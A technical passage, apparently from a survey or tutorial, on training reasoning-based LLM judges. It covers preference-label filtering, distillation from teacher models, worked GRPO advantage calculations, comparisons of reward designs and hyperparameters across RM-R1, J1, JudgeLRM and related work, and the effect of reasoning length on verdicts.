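*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used nearly the same procedure on an earlier dataset and reported the agreement at each stage. The raw scores had a kappa of 0.489, which is only moderate. Keeping the three closest scores and dropping the 10% of pairs whose scores were still too widely spread raised it to 0.843. Removing the pairs that rounded to 0, which were 22% of the samples, raised it to 0.878. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), where annotators rated single responses, agreement on helpfulness similarly rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality checks, and the final dataset excluded about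 half of all annotations.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested HelpSteer3's released scores by hiding one annotator's score and predicting its direction from the others, using only pairs where the others agreed with each other. The hidden annotator agreed with them 96.35% of the time when their preference was weak, averaging 1 to 1.5 points, and 100% of the time when it was stronger. Khorasani et al. warn that this doesn't imply universal agreement. If two of three scores are +2, HelpSteer3's filter discards the pair when the third is below 0, so any third score that remains must be positive. The 100% therefore results from the filter and would appear whatever the annotators thought of the discarded pairs.

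The disagreement matters because reinforcement learning treats the label as the right answer. Suppose a fraction ε of labels, chosen at random, contradict what most people would prefer. A judge that matches most people with probability a then matches the labels with probability

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + a(1-2\varepsilon)$$

If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a perfect judge scores 90% and a judge that is right 80% of the time scores 74%. If the reward is 1 for matching the label and −1 for a mismatch, a correct verdict earns 0.8 on average instead of 1. Random errors therefore weaken the training signal without changing its direction.

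However, label errors don't average out on a single pair. If the label is wrong, unsound judgments earn more reward than sound ones every time the judge is trained on that pair. Errors can also be systematic. If hurried annotators tend to pick the longer response, the judge can learn to do the same and earn more reward for it.

Filtering reduces both problems but leaves the judge with the clearer cases. The judge's accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs therefore measures how well it does where people mostly agree, and its accuracy is likely to be lower on questions where people disagree.

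Turning a preference score into a winner also discards how strong the preference was. When training scalar models, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues multiplied the loss on each pair by 1, 2 or 3, so that "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better". This raised the RewardBench score from 91.5% to 92.7%. The RM-R1 reward is 1 or −1 regardless of strength. More pairs per prompt could make up for some of the lost detail, but Khorasani and colleagues count only one distinct pair for 97% of the prompts in HelpSteer3's training set, and for those prompts a single winner is the judge's only evidence of which criteria mattered.

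### Keeping pairs of middling difficulty

GRPO can learn from a pair only when the judge's attempts at it earn different rewards. Pairs that the judge always gets right or always gets wrong therefore waste computation, even if their labels are reliable.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, filter out such pairs when training STEP-GRM, a judge also rewarded for its verdicts on individual criteria. They start with about 109,000 pairs from Skywork 80K, HelpSteer3 and the mathematics and code sets used by RM-R1. After initial supervised training, the judge attempts each remaining pair eight times. The researchers keep the pairs it gets right two to six times and sample 5,000 of them for reinforcement learning. They run this test after supervised training because that training changes which pairs are hard.

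Eight attempts give a rough estimate of difficulty. If the judge has a 95% chance of judging a pair correctly, the pair passes the filter about 6% of the time. At 90%, it passes 19% of the time, and at 50%, 93%. The same figures apply in reverse to wrong labels. If the judge rejects a wrong label 95% of the time, its verdict matches the label in only 5% of attempts, so the filter will very probably remove the pair.

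But the judge also matches the label about half the time when it is guessing. It may be guessing because the pair is hard and it can still learn from it, or because the two responses are equally good and the label is arbitrary. The filter keeps both kinds of pair, so it is good at removing labels that the judge confidently rejects but poor at removing arbitrary ones. This is a reason to deal with annotator disagreement before filtering.

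The 8-billion-parameter STEP-GRM judge scored 87.2% on RewardBench and 75.7% on RM-Bench after reinforcement learning on the 5,000 selected pairs. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge, which had 64,000 pairs for this stage, scored 85.2% and 70.2%. The judges have different base models and rewards, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the filter, but a few thousand pairs are evidently enough for a competitive judge.

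### Learning from a stronger model's reasoning

Many developers begin with distillation and send the model into reinforcement learning only afterwards.

The RM-R1 team set aside about 8,700 pairs for this, or 12% of the total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first teacher, disagreed with the label on about a quarter of them, mostly on the harder chat questions. To correct these, o3 received the prompt, the failed reasoning and the correct answer, and wrote new reasoning that led to that answer. Each training example is the reasoning followed by the label. The judge, written r_θ, learns by minimising

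$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log r_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the input with both responses, y is the teacher's text, and y_t is its t-th token, a word or piece of a word. If the judge gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the loss. If it gives it 0.1, the token adds 2.30. Training therefore makes the teacher's wording more likely, token by token.

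Every token counts equally in this sum. In a 500-token judgment, one token is the letter that names the winner, and nearly all the rest are rationale. If the teacher reaches the right verdict but makes a false claim in its rationale, the judge learns that claim too.

This is more worrying when the teacher was given the answer in advance. Suppose two models each write a wedding toast, one funny and one sincere, and the label favours the funny one. A teacher that sees the label can praise the funny toast's lightness and call the other solemn. If the label favoured the sincere toast, the teacher could praise its warmth and call the jokes in the other glib. Both rationales would be fluent, but neither would help a judge that has to choose without the label. RM-R1 has roughly 2,200 examples produced this way, mainly on chat questions, where labels are often a matter of taste. Some of Claude's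 "mistakes" on those questions were probably reasonable disagreements with the annotators, and o3 then had to write rationales supporting the annotators' choices.

Chen and colleagues use a different method for STEP-GRM. A large Qwen model acts as the teacher and writes a judgment of each pair, which they keep only if its verdict matches the label. The teacher is not told which verdict to justify, but it would match half the labels by guessing, so some weak reasoning survives. The filter also removes every pair on which the teacher and the annotators disagree, so the judge learns only those of the annotators' preferences that the teacher shares.

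Imitation can also make a judge worse. Xu and colleagues trained CompassJudger-7B on Llama 3.1 70B's judgments of the J4R pairs, and its accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 49.1% to 42.9%. DPO on judgments from the same teacher lowered it to 46.6%, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 52.0%. J4R's variant of GRPO, designed to make the judge less sensitive to the order of the responses, raised it to 56.9%. The researchers suggest that the teacher's text was too unlike the student's own, and that a student can't easily surpass its teacher. Llama 3.1 70B is also a weaker teacher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3.

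Training a judge on reasons written by people doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to write the annotators' justifications before naming the winner. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% when trained to name only the winner. The justifications helped on hard chat questions (82.2% against 80.0%) but hurt on mathematics and code (84.9% against 90.9%). One likely reason for the drop is that a short comment on why a solution is better seldom includes the working needed to check it.

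### How much distillation adds

The RM-R1 team measured the effect of each part of its training by adding the parts one at a time to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. These are the resulting accuracies on RewardBench:

| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
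| With rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| With rubrics and task classification | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| The same, with distillation first | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

The full method gains 5.6 points, and reinforcement learning alone accounts for 3.7 of them, about two-thirds. The team concludes that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient because it does not match the full method. The remaining steps do raise the score from 89.5 to 91.4, removing about 18% of the errors, but the conclusion is an odd description of reinforcement learning, which produces the largest single gain in the table.

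The team also writes that distillation improves performance "across all axes", although the reasoning score fell from 96.3% to 95.2%. The average improved only because the score in ordinary chat rose by 3 points, or about 11 of the 358 examples. The untrained model had scored 95.8% on the same questions, so distillation mostly restored chat performance that the model had lost during reinforcement learning.

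The gain attributed to each step depends on the order of the steps. Distillation comes last in the table, when little room for improvement is left. In a separate experiment, the same model scored 89.0% on RewardBench after distillation alone, a gain of 3.2 points from only 8,700 examples. Either method alone gives more than half of the total gain, so the model must learn much of the same thing from both.

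That experiment also compared training on reasoning with training on bare answers, in which the model learns to output the winner without a rationale:

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers, all pairs | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Distillation, then bare answers on all pairs | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
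| Bare answers, distillation pairs only | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| Distillation only | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |

When trained on all the data, the full method averages 81.2%, compared with 77.4% for training on bare answers. The difference is half a point on RewardBench but 7.1 points on RMB, which tests everyday helpfulness and harmlessness. Distillation alone achieves most of the gain on RMB, scoring 72.0%, and its overall average is higher than that of training on bare answers with roughly eight times as many pairs. Training the distilled model further on bare answers lowers its RMB score to 65.4%.

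These results make a better case for distillation than the ablation does. RewardBench, the only benchmark in the ablation, is the one on which the training methods differ least. It also has artefacts. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that in its mathematics pairs only the chosen response has its answer in a box. An RMB score for reinforcement learning without distillation is missing. A score close to 66% would mean the team's reading is right, whereas one close to 73% would mean distillation is convenient but not necessary.

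Evidence from other studies is mixed on whether a judge needs distillation before reinforcement learning. In the RM-R1 team's runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning without distillation became unstable near the end and the reward dropped sharply, while the distilled model improved steadily. Wang, Zeng and colleagues failed to train a generative judge by reinforcement learning from Llama 3.3 70B, and succeeded only after switching to a related model that had already learned to reason. But Xu and colleagues used no distillation and raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 35.9% to 46.0% on average over three sets of reasoning tests. Starting from CompassJudger-7B, they reached 50.4%. They think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more often produce good reasoning that it already produces sometimes, which would explain why the better starting model ended up ahead. If so,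 distillation should help most when a model rarely reasons well about a pair of responses on its own. It may also have benefits besides accuracy, since judges trained without it can mislead the policies they score.

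## Training the judge with GRPO

By this stage the developer has a set of labelled pairs and a language model that can write judgments, sometimes after distillation. During reinforcement learning, the model judges each pair several times, and training makes the judgments that match the label more likely. Most reasoning judges are trained with GRPO, but their reward functions and settings differ.

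### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. GRPO is a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second model to predict how much reward an unfinished output will earn. That second model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. GRPO replaces this second model by sampling several outputs for the same question and comparing each one's reward with the group's average.

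For a judge, a training step goes like this:

1. Take a pair from the dataset. The judge's input, q, contains the prompt, both responses and the instructions for judging.
2. Sample G judgments of the pair, o₁ to o_G, from the judge as it stands. Each judgment is one rollout.
3. Extract the verdict from each judgment with a simple program. The verdict is usually a letter between two tags.
4. Compare each verdict with the label and compute a reward, r_i.
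5. Standardise the rewards within the group to get each rollout's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

6. Adjust the judge's parameters, θ, to increase the objective

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}\right], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big)$$

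Here J_i is the contribution of judgment i, n_i is its number of tokens, and t counts through them. The ratio ρ compares the probability of a token under the judge being trained, π_θ, with its probability under π_old, the version that wrote the judgment:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The last term, D, estimates how far the judge has moved from π_ref, a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty:

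$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

with both probabilities taken for the same token. D is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose the judge attempts the ocean pair eight times. The user asked for two species, and the label favours response A, which names two. Six judgments choose A and two choose B. With a reward of 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, the mean is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. The correct judgments lie 0.5 above it and the wrong ones 1.5 below, so the standard deviation is

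$$\sqrt{\frac{6 \times 0.5^2 + 2 \times 1.5^2}{8}} = \sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.866$$

Each correct judgment has an advantage of 0.5/0.866 = +0.58, and each wrong one has −1.5/0.866 = −1.73. The advantages add up to zero, so the rarer outcome always has the advantage that is larger in magnitude.

Clipping limits how far the judge can move from one batch. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a correct judgment contains a word to which the old judge gave a probability of 30%. Raising that probability increases the objective until it reaches 36%, where the ratio is 1.2, and raising it further adds nothing. If the word is in a wrong judgment, lowering its probability stops increasing the objective at 24%. *DeepSeekMath* updates the model only once per batch of samples, when every ratio is still 1, so clipping has no effect. *RM-R1* collects judgments in batches of 1,024 and updates the judge on 128 at a time. By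 the second of these eight updates, the judge is no longer the model that wrote the judgments, so clipping can have an effect.

### What the judge learns from a group

If the eight verdicts are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The judge then learns nothing from the pair. Only the KL penalty, if there is one, affects the update, and it pulls the judge back towards its starting point.

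Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often this happens. If each attempt is correct with probability p, a group of G is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. The same formula gives these figures for a judge, using the group sizes of J1 (5), RM-R1 (7) and *DeepSeekMath* (64):

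| Judge's accuracy on the pair | Groups of 5 | Groups of 7 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| 75% | 24% | 13% | 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 48% | 0.1% |

More of the computation is therefore wasted as the judge improves. STEP-GRM reduces this waste before training by filtering for examples of medium difficulty. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, reduces it during training by discarding unanimous groups and sampling more prompts to replace them.

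When a group is split, every token in a judgment receives the same advantage. Suppose that in one of the six correct judgments of the ocean pair, the judge writes that A gives the two species requested, and in another it writes that A is better because short answers are always better. Every token in both gets +0.58. Suppose that in one of the wrong judgments, the judge correctly writes that B names three species, then chooses B for its detail. The correct observation gets −1.73, like the rest of that judgment. GRPO can favor good reasoning over bad only by averaging over many judgments, and only if good reasoning leads to the right verdict more often.

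Dividing by n_i also makes the effect of each token depend on the length of the judgment. Each token in a wrong judgment carries a penalty of 1.73/200, or about 0.0087, if the judgment has 200 tokens, but only about 0.0017 if it has 1,000. A judge can therefore reduce the penalty per token by writing more when it is wrong. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this kind of bias in GRPO and warns that it can make incorrect outputs progressively longer.

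### Rewards for a two-way verdict

The simplest rewards for correct and wrong verdicts are 1 and −1, as in *RM-R1*, or 1 and 0, as in J1. The two schemes are equivalent when advantages are standardised, even though only the first penalises a wrong verdict. In the ocean example, rewards of 1 and 0 have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The advantages are 0.25/0.433 = +0.58 and −0.75/0.433 = −1.73, the same as with rewards of 1 and −1. Subtracting the mean cancels any constant added to every reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any positive factor that multiplies every reward.

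Whitehouse and colleagues also tried adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts when training their 8-billion-parameter J1 judge. Accuracy fell from 73.4% to 70.8% on RM-Bench and rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench. They conclude that rewarding only correct verdicts works best. But if they standardised rewards in the usual way and treated unreadable verdicts as wrong, the two reward rules should have produced the same training signal. The differences in accuracy would then be due to chance variation between training runs, and gaps of two or three points in similar experiments would deserve little weight.

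Adding a third reward level changes the advantages. Wang and colleagues' work on rewards from human critiques gives −1 for an invalid format, 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus if the critique resembles a human's. Suppose a group has five right verdicts, two wrong ones and one judgment with no readable verdict, and ignore the bonus. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are +0.71 for the right verdicts, −0.71 for the wrong ones and −2.12 for the unreadable judgment. If the reward were only 1 or −1, with the unreadable judgment counted as wrong, all three failures would get −1.29. The extra penalty therefore pushes the judge harder towards correct formatting and less hard away from wrong verdicts.

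That trade is useful while the judge still produces many unreadable outputs. Once it has learned the format, the penalty never applies, and a bonus for good formatting cancels out just as UniRRM's does. The *RM-R1* judges trained without distillation received such a bonus, earning 1 for a correct verdict plus 1 for correct format. The distilled judges already followed the format, and adding the bonus made no significant difference. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains models to solve problems rather than judge, omits format rewards on the grounds that they can hinder exploration.

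### JudgeLRM's graded reward

In JudgeLRM, Chen and colleagues ask for more than a winner. The judge scores each response from 1 to 10, and the reward compares its scores, s₁ and s₂, with GPT-4's scores for the same responses, s₁\* and s₂\*. Four terms make up the total:

| Term | Reward |
|---|---|
| Format | 1 if all tags are correct and in order; −0.5 if a score is outside 1 to 10; −1 for severe errors |
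| Relation | 2 if the scores put the responses in the same order as the label, or tie them when the label does; −1.5 otherwise |
| Absolute | 1 if both scores are exact; 0.6 if the relation is right and the two errors add up to 2 or less; 0 otherwise |
| Confidence | 0.2 if the relation is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as in the label; 0 otherwise |

Suppose GPT-4 gave the responses 8 and 5. These are the rewards for five well-formatted judgments:

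| Judge's scores | Relation | Absolute | Confidence | Total with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 9 and 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 7 and 5 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 10 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 and 8 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The relation term dominates, so the judge is still rewarded mainly for picking the winner. The absolute term rewards it for using the scale as GPT-4 does. The confidence term rewards wide gaps between the two scores. Scores of 9 and 4 earn more than 7 and 5, although 7 and 5 are closer to the label, so the judge does better to exaggerate the difference when its size is uncertain. The name "confidence" overstates what this term measures, which is only the distance between the two scores and not how often the judge is right when that distance is large.

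Chen and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter judge without the absolute and confidence terms. On human-labelled comparisons, its F1 score fell from 75.05 to 70.36 and its agreement with the labels from 78.28% to 75.78%. They removed both terms together, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus for wide gaps contributes anything.

Graded rewards also let the judge learn from a group whose verdicts are all correct, because some scores are closer than others. But standardisation can inflate trivial differences. Suppose eight judgments earn identical rewards, except that one also gets the confidence bonus of 0.2. The mean rises by 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.066, which gives that judgment an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. These are the same advantages as in a group with one correct verdict and seven wrong ones. A small reward term can therefore determine the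 whole update once the judge reliably earns the rest of the reward.

### Rewards for scoring one response

A pointwise judge sees a single response, so it cannot pick a winner. Whitehouse and colleagues train one from ordinary preference pairs by having it score the two responses separately, from 0 to 10 with up to one decimal place. The judge gets a reward of 1 only if the preferred response scores higher. This encourages only the right order, so scores of 9.1 and 9.0 receive the same reward as 9 and 2.

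Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, have a score for every response, because a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, supplies them as whole numbers from 0 to 9. If the label is s and the judge's score is ŝ, the reward is

$$r = \frac{81 - (\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

The largest possible error is 9, and its square is 81, so r runs from 0 to 1 for valid scores. An invalid score gets −1. If the label is 7, the reward is 1 for a score of 7, 0.99 for 6, 0.95 for 5 and 0.80 for 3. These rewards are close together, but standardisation spreads them out. In a group of four judgments with those scores, the advantages are +0.82, +0.67, +0.20 and −1.69. The score of 5 is two points off but is still slightly reinforced, because the score of 3 lowers the group's average.

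Squared error penalizes large mistakes far more than small ones, which encourages a judge to choose scores in the middle when it is uncertain. Suppose a poem is equally likely to be labelled 3 or 9, depending on whether the labeller likes its style. Choosing either score gives an average reward of 0.78, while choosing 6 gives 0.89, even though 6 is never correct. A developer who wants the judge to choose one of the likely scores may prefer a reward for exact matches.

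The penalty for invalid output can overwhelm these distinctions. Suppose the label is 7 and seven of eight judgments give scores of 7, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5 and 5, while the eighth never reaches a score. The invalid judgment gets an advantage of −2.64, the exact scores get +0.40 and the scores of 5 get +0.33, so this group trains the judge almost entirely to produce a valid score. Before reinforcement learning, 5 to 10% of the judges' outputs were badly formed, so about 34 to 57% of groups of eight would have contained at least one. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues found that the GRPO stage mainly improved formatting, cutting failures to below 1%.

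Pointwise training has failed in other ways too. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) developed ToolRM, a family of judges for models that call outside software such as a flight-booking service. Their first pointwise judge learned to reproduce the distribution of scores in the training set and did poorly on unfamiliar tasks. They switched to training on pairs of responses, with a reward of 1 or 0. The best resulting judge, with 4 billion parameters, improved from 57.6% to 71.9% on their tool-use benchmark.

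### J1's recipe from start to finish

J1 shows that GRPO can train a judge without distillation. Whitehouse and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which already followed instructions, and trained them on 17,000 synthetic pairs from everyday prompts and 5,000 from competition mathematics problems. In each mathematics pair, the rejected response reached the wrong answer.

The prompt tells the judge to set out its criteria, compare the responses in detail, write a reference answer where that would help, and finish with a verdict of A or B. It also warns against favouring a response for its position or length. The judge sees each pair in both orders. The reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, though one version requires the judge to be right in both orders.

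The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 69.5% to 85.7% on RewardBench and from 54.0% to 73.4% on RM-Bench. On the same benchmarks, the 70-billion-parameter model improved from 85.4% to 93.3% and from 69.5% to 82.7%. Changing the judge's prompt or output format made little difference. On RewardBench, the smaller model reached 85.8% when prompted to write an evaluation plan and then carry it out, 85.8% when it scored both responses instead of naming a winner, and 85.1% when it gave both scores and a verdict. Scores are still useful because they show how strong a preference is and let a developer rank more than two responses.

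### Settings that developers disagree about

The table compares four judges with the mathematics model for which GRPO was invented.

| | *DeepSeekMath* | *RM-R1* | J1, 8B | ToolRM | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per input | 64 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Learning rate (millionths) | 1 | 1 at 7B, 0.5 at 32B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KL coefficient, β | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.01 | None | None |
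| Longest output, tokens | 1,024 | 8,192 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

In ordinary RLHF, the KL penalty keeps the policy from drifting into text that the reward model scores too highly. A judge trained on labels is rewarded by a fixed rule, so it has no learned reward model to exploit, although it can still exploit shortcuts in the data. Li and colleagues drop the penalty to let the judge make fuller use of the reward. *Reasoning Curriculum* and *AgentMath* (2025), both about solving problems, drop it to encourage exploration. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty brought no improvement.

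The evidence for the penalty comes from the smaller J1 judge. Whitehouse and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0, and chose 0.01 for its accuracy on development data. Without the penalty, accuracy was lower on RM-Bench (69.8% compared with 73.4%) but slightly higher on JudgeBench (42.9% compared with 42.0%). The RM-Bench gap is only a little wider than the gap between their two equivalent rewards, so it may not mean much. They used no penalty for the 70-billion-parameter judge. In *RM-R1* the penalty is too weak to have much effect. If the judge doubles the probability of a word from 30% to 60%, D is 0.19, and multiplying it by the coefficient of 0.001 gives a penalty of 0.0002, compared with an advantage of around 1.

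Liu and colleagues also raise the upper clipping limit to 0.3 to encourage exploration, while keeping the lower limit at 0.2. With an upper limit of 0.2, a word with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping removes the incentive to increase it further, while a word at 50% can rise to 60%. Unusual words, such as the "wait" that begins a second look at a response, are therefore slow to become common.

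**Dividing by the standard deviation.** *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also removes the division by output length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, explains the objection to dividing by the standard deviation with a group split seven to one. The group's standard deviation is small, so dividing by it inflates the advantages and gives very easy and very hard questions more influence than they should have.

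That is true of individual rollouts, but the total effect of a group is different. Bay and Yearick show that with rewards of 0 and 1, the update for a group is a weight times the difference between two average directions, one that makes the right answers more likely and one that makes the wrong answers more likely. The weight is σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, if the advantages are divided by σ, and σ² if they are not.

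| Correct out of eight | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Weight with division | Weight without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

A group split evenly between correct and incorrect responses has the most weight whether or not GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The division only narrows the gap between even and uneven splits, so a group split seven to one has 66% of the weight of an even split with the division and 44% without it. In Bay and Yearick's simulated training run, GRPO improved on the hardest questions, while Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, stalled on them.

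When training a judge, giving hard pairs extra weight can also give wrong labels extra weight. If only one judgment in eight matches the label, the pair may be hard or the label may be wrong, and standard GRPO gives the matching judgment an advantage of +2.65 in both cases. Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, would therefore suit noisy preference labels better than it suits mathematics, at least in principle. RM-R1, JudgeLRM, ToolRM and the judges of Liu and colleagues all keep the division.

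Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also changes the scale of the updates, so a learning rate chosen for one version may not suit the other. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that advantages shrink nearly threefold in a group of eight with one correct output. Both versions also ignore groups whose outputs are all correct or all wrong, which causes a bias that *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses. If a judge is right about a pair 95% of the time, the groups of eight that are not ignored each contain at least one mistake, so their average accuracy is at most 87.5%. The group average then understates the judge's accuracy on that pair, and correct judgments get advantages that are too large.

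**Group size.** Judges use much smaller groups than *DeepSeekMath* did. Even with seven rollouts per pair, one pass through *RM-R1*'s 64,000 pairs takes 448,000 judgments. Bay and Yearick's calculations suggest that small groups are reasonable for pairs of medium difficulty. If the judge is right half the time, a group of eight gives on average 93% of the update that a very large group would. If the judge is right 5% of the time, a group of eight gives 54% of that update, and reaching 95% would take 69 rollouts. Small groups therefore work best with a filter that removes very easy and very hard pairs.

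**Learning rate and length.** Learning rates are low and vary little. *RM-R1*'s rates for reinforcement learning are a fifth to a quarter of those it uses for distillation, and Liu and colleagues' is a tenth. Larger models usually get lower rates. Maximum length varies more, and it affects the reward as well as the compute required. Under most of these rules, a judgment that reaches the limit before its verdict counts as a failure, however good its reasoning. A tight limit therefore trains the judge to be brief, even if the developer didn't intend that.

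### Why a two-way verdict is a weak signal

GRPO became popular through mathematics, where a correct answer is good evidence of correct reasoning. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, whereas a judge guessing between two responses is right half the time. Wang and colleagues argue that outcome-only rewards therefore suit judges poorly, because many judgments earn the reward without a sound critique. Developers of mathematics datasets often remove multiple-choice questions for the same reason, or rewrite them so that the model has to produce the answer itself. A pairwise judge's question can't be rewritten this way, because the task is to choose between two responses.

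Suppose half of a judge's attempts at a pair rest on sound reasoning and always reach the right verdict, while the other half are guesses. Then 75% of its verdicts are right, and a third of those are lucky guesses. With four options instead of two, a fifth of the right verdicts would be lucky, and with a thousand options, about one in a thousand would be.

In a group of eight, four judgments would be sound, and on average two of the four guesses would also be right. This is the same six-to-two split as in the ocean example, so the two lucky guesses get the same advantage as the sound judgments, +0.58. The two unlucky ones get −1.73, which brings the average for guesses down to −0.58. Sound judgments still average 1.15 more than guesses. On a mathematics problem with the same mix and no lucky guesses, the advantages would be +1 and −1, a difference of 2. Lucky guesses therefore reduce the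 difference by over 40%, which more data can partly make up for.

The situation is worse when the judge can't tell which response is better. Its verdicts then tend to split evenly between right and wrong, and GRPO weights even splits most heavily. In mathematics, an even split usually means that the model can solve the problem but doesn't do so reliably, so there is something to reinforce. When a judge is guessing, the rationales that lead to right verdicts are no better than those that lead to wrong ones, so the update pushes the rationale in a random direction.

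Guessing is harder when the judge has to match two scores instead of picking a letter. A judge that picks two scores from 1 to 10 at random will match both of JudgeLRM's labels about once in a hundred attempts, which may be one reason the absolute term helped. But the exact scores depend partly on how GPT-4 tends to score, so the target is also more arbitrary. J1's pointwise reward doesn't make guessing harder, because two random scores are in the right order almost half the time.

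A shortcut that agrees with the labels more often than chance, such as always picking the longer response, does not cancel out over thousands of pairs the way random guesses tend to.

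## How much reasoning to pay for per verdict

A reasoning judge uses more compute the more it writes, and the developer can adjust the amount even after training. The developer can allow a longer rationale, or have the judge assess the same pair several times and combine the results. Either can add a lot of compute. The 8-billion-parameter judge built by Wu and colleagues takes 0.12 seconds to name a winner in its first token, and 27 seconds if it reasons first.

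### Longer rationales

The main experiment on reasoning length, in *RM-R1*, tested a 14-billion-parameter model that already reasoned at length, with limits of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens per judgment. Average accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB rose clearly with the limit.

However, the limit applied during training as well as in use, so the experiment compares five different judges. Under the 512-token limit, a model that tended to write long rationales probably often ran out of tokens before giving its verdict and was penalised for it. Its lower accuracy may therefore come from poorer training as well as shorter reasoning. The result is useful to a developer choosing a limit before training, but it doesn't show how changing the limit would affect a judge that is already trained.

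*Reward Reasoning Model* tests that case by capping the reasoning of already trained judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with a small allowance afterwards for stating the verdict. Accuracy on RewardBench rose with the cap at all three sizes. But a judge that is cut off partway has to choose from an unfinished analysis, so part of the rise comes from fewer interruptions. Neither experiment shows that a judge improves if it writes more than it normally would.

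Reasoning can also turn a right verdict into a wrong one. Wu and colleagues ran their 8-billion-parameter judge on every pair both ways and counted the changes:

| Benchmark | Right both ways | Reasoning fixes the verdict | Reasoning spoils it | Wrong both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 80.9% | 11.2% | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| RM-Bench | 76.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% | 7.8% |
| JudgeBench | 46.4% | 25.7% | 18.1% | 9.7% |

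On JudgeBench, reasoning changes whether the verdict is right on 44% of pairs, for a net gain of under 8 points.

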